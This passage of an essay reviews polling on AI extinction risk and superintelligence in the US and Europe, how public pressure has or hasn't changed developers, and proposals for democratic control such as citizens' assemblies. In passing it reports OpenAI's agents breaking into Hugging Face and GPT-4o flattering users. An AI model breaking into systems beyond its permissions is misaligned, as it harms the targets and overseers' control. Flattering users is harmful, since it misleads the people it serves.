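Answers about danger vary just as much. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are compatible, since people often worry about things they consider unlikely. Many people were already worried in May 2023, when 61% of the 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed AI could threaten civilisation (De Gent, 2023, *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's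 Future, Poll Finds*).

Some pollsters work for groups that campaign on the issue. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording may have raised that figure, since few people will argue against being careful. But Reuters/Ipsos used plainer wording in 2026 and got almost the same result, with 73% putting safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the US in front. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters also favoured a careful approach. The preference for caution therefore doesn't seem to result from how campaigners worded their questions.

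Just before the November elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. This opposition doesn't amount to rejecting AI altogether. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, though the question was about AI in general and people may think differently about superintelligence.

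### Who should be in charge, and how much voters care

Most Americans want more AI regulation but disagree about who should do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. In the December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), the tech industry itself was the most popular choice to oversee AI, at 28%, followed by state governments at 26%, Congress at 24% and the president at 11%.

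This seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Part of the explanation is that Fox split government into three options, which together got 61%, more than twice the industry's share. But voters don't have much faith in government either. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that in another Fox News poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

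Politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't decide votes. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. The survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the warnings of September 2026, so the 6% may have risen since. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the poll question didn't test whether they would give up a candidate who agreed with them about taxes or abortion. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which makes it harder for them to vote on the issue.

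### Opinion outside the United States

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, surveying more than 2,000 people in each country. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and 55% to 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. American opinion is therefore fairly typical of these countries.

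In several of the countries Public First polled, most people would accept falling behind other countries if it made AI safer, as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports. Most of these countries have little to lose, since only France has a developer near the front. In the United States, almost half of Trump voters said the country should not give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks. The poll didn't cover China, where public opinion would matter most to an agreement with the United States.

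### What public pressure has changed

Elections are the most obvious way for citizens to influence AI projects. Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. After the elections, Sanders called on the "new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Trump could veto the bill even if it is popular, and there is no sign that any developer has changed its plans because of it. The industry can also spend on elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

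State legislators have achieved more than Congress, but even California's disclosure law, SB 53, has changed developers' paperwork more than their research, and it doesn't require them to get permission before they train a model.

Local opposition can stop construction. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats. In September 2025, after residents campaigned against its plan for a large data centre in Indianapolis, Google withdrew the plan shortly before the city council was due to vote, but carried on building elsewhere.

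If enough towns refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and all the American projects might slow down. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, opposes massive data centres in his state, and some leaders there and in New York have approved moratoriums. But people mostly object to the centres' noise, energy use and environmental effects. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* distinguishes this opposition from the fear of extinction. A company could satisfy many neighbours with a quiet building and its own power supply, and then use the computers inside to automate its research.

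Lawsuits have cost AI developers money but have not made them give up their models. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the copies, but it did not have to withdraw any model. The payment was about 1% of the money Anthropic had raised by June 2026.

Customers can change a company's decisions within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. GPT-4o's flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that spring. Customers can make a company offer the AI they like, which isn't necessarily the safest one, and people who never use AI can't threaten to stop using it.

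Protest has had less visible effect. In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, spent weeks on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month. In November 2026 protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London, and no developer has announced any change in response. Marches might still have an indirect effect if they persuade more voters to treat AI as a priority.

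Pressure from their own staff came closest to changing how developers work. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The staff letter on pacing the frontier came before Amodei's essay and the two companies' promises to admit evaluators, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which had already caused widespread alarm. Employees also don't represent the public, since they are unusually well paid and many own shares.

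### Did anyone agree to this?

Some critics think that the public has lost its say because people have come to see superintelligence as unavoidable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that experts have for decades expected human-level AI in about twenty years or less, and the date keeps moving. That is close enough to justify huge investment now but too far away for anyone to hold the forecasters to account. The forecasts then attract money and researchers, which makes the predicted future more likely. Once people accept that superintelligence will come, they stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to make it safe. O'Sullivan thinks that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

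He regards the pursuit of AGI as a choice about values that citizens are competent to make. In his view, people can debate AI without knowing how developers train a neural network, just as they can debate transport policy without knowing how an engine works.

There is some evidence that people feel powerless. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Even Alexander Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, has urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, though the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said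 Meta would slow down.

O'Sullivan also thinks that talk of extinction helps the companies, because it makes them look indispensable and public debate look like a luxury. That doesn't fit well with the events of 2026, when researchers' warnings were followed by a bill to ban superintelligence and strong public support for it. His point about slipping dates is also weaker now that Anthropic reports that AI already leads a quarter of its research. But neither objection affects his main claim that the public should decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, even if it is close and dangerous.

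Defenders of the developers can answer that elected governments are free to intervene, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. Americans also elected a president who opposes slowing AI development. Companies don't normally need a vote before they build something legal, and there was no referendum on the car or the Internet.

However, we usually treat businesses differently when they might kill people who never agreed to the risk. For example, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear power station. No American law yet requires a licence to train a frontier model, even though Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. It also seems a stretch to treat the 2024 election as consent to that risk, since few people base their vote on AI and 44% of Trump's voters would like a pause.

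The other defence is that foreign rivals will not wait. In 2023 Altman argued that people in liberal democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than that of authoritarian governments, and Microsoft's Brad Smith warned against letting China race ahead, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that pollsters for the AI Policy Institute put five versions of this argument to 1,118 Americans in September 2023, and a majority rejected each one. AP-NORC found in 2026 that slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China highly important, compared with 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control.

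These answers show what Americans would prefer, but the developers' argument depends on what China would do, which a poll of Americans can't settle. If China would continue regardless, an American vote to stop would decide only which country took the risk, but if China would stop too, the developers' argument fails. They need evidence about China before they can cite its behaviour as a reason to override what their own public wants, and the evidence that the Chinese government is racing is weak.

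### A share or a vote

Public ownership would give citizens part of the profits. If Sanders's proposed 50% tax took half of Anthropic, the stake would be worth about $1,900 per American at the company's value after its first day of trading. To influence the company as well, the public fund holding the stake would need enough votes to overrule the founders. It would also need trustees whom the president couldn't simply replace, because otherwise the president could control how the fund votes.

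Ownership can also change what the owners want. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and politicians there find the dividend very hard to cut. Americans who received a yearly cheque from AI companies might become less keen on a pause in AI development, while people in other countries would face the same danger without the cheque.

O'Sullivan suggests public or cooperative ownership of computing power instead. This could let universities and communities build AI for their own purposes, but a public data centre wouldn't restrain a private project such as Google's unless the public body also controlled chips that the project couldn't replace.

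He also proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen group of people hears from experts, discusses an issue and makes recommendations. He wants them to have real authority over matters such as a city's use of facial recognition. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's ban on abortion and recommended ending it. Voters agreed in a binding referendum in May 2018. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate measures in 2019 and 2020, but they had to rely on President Macron's promise to pass on their proposals unfiltered. He and parliament then rejected or weakened many of them.

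An assembly on superintelligence would need the same kind of link to a decision, as well as balanced information, which opinion polls rarely provide. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) provides some by giving people background and arguments for and against each AI policy before they answer, but it takes only about 20 minutes. Assembly members would also have to learn what unreleased models can do, and companies now mostly keep that secret.

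Companies have experimented with public input on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The participants could influence how the model behaved but not whether Anthropic built a more powerful one.

Time may be the hardest problem. More than a year passed between the Irish assembly's vote on abortion and the referendum, and an intelligence explosion could be over sooner. An assembly would therefore have to set conditions in advance, such as how much of its research a company may hand over to AI before it must stop and ask permission.
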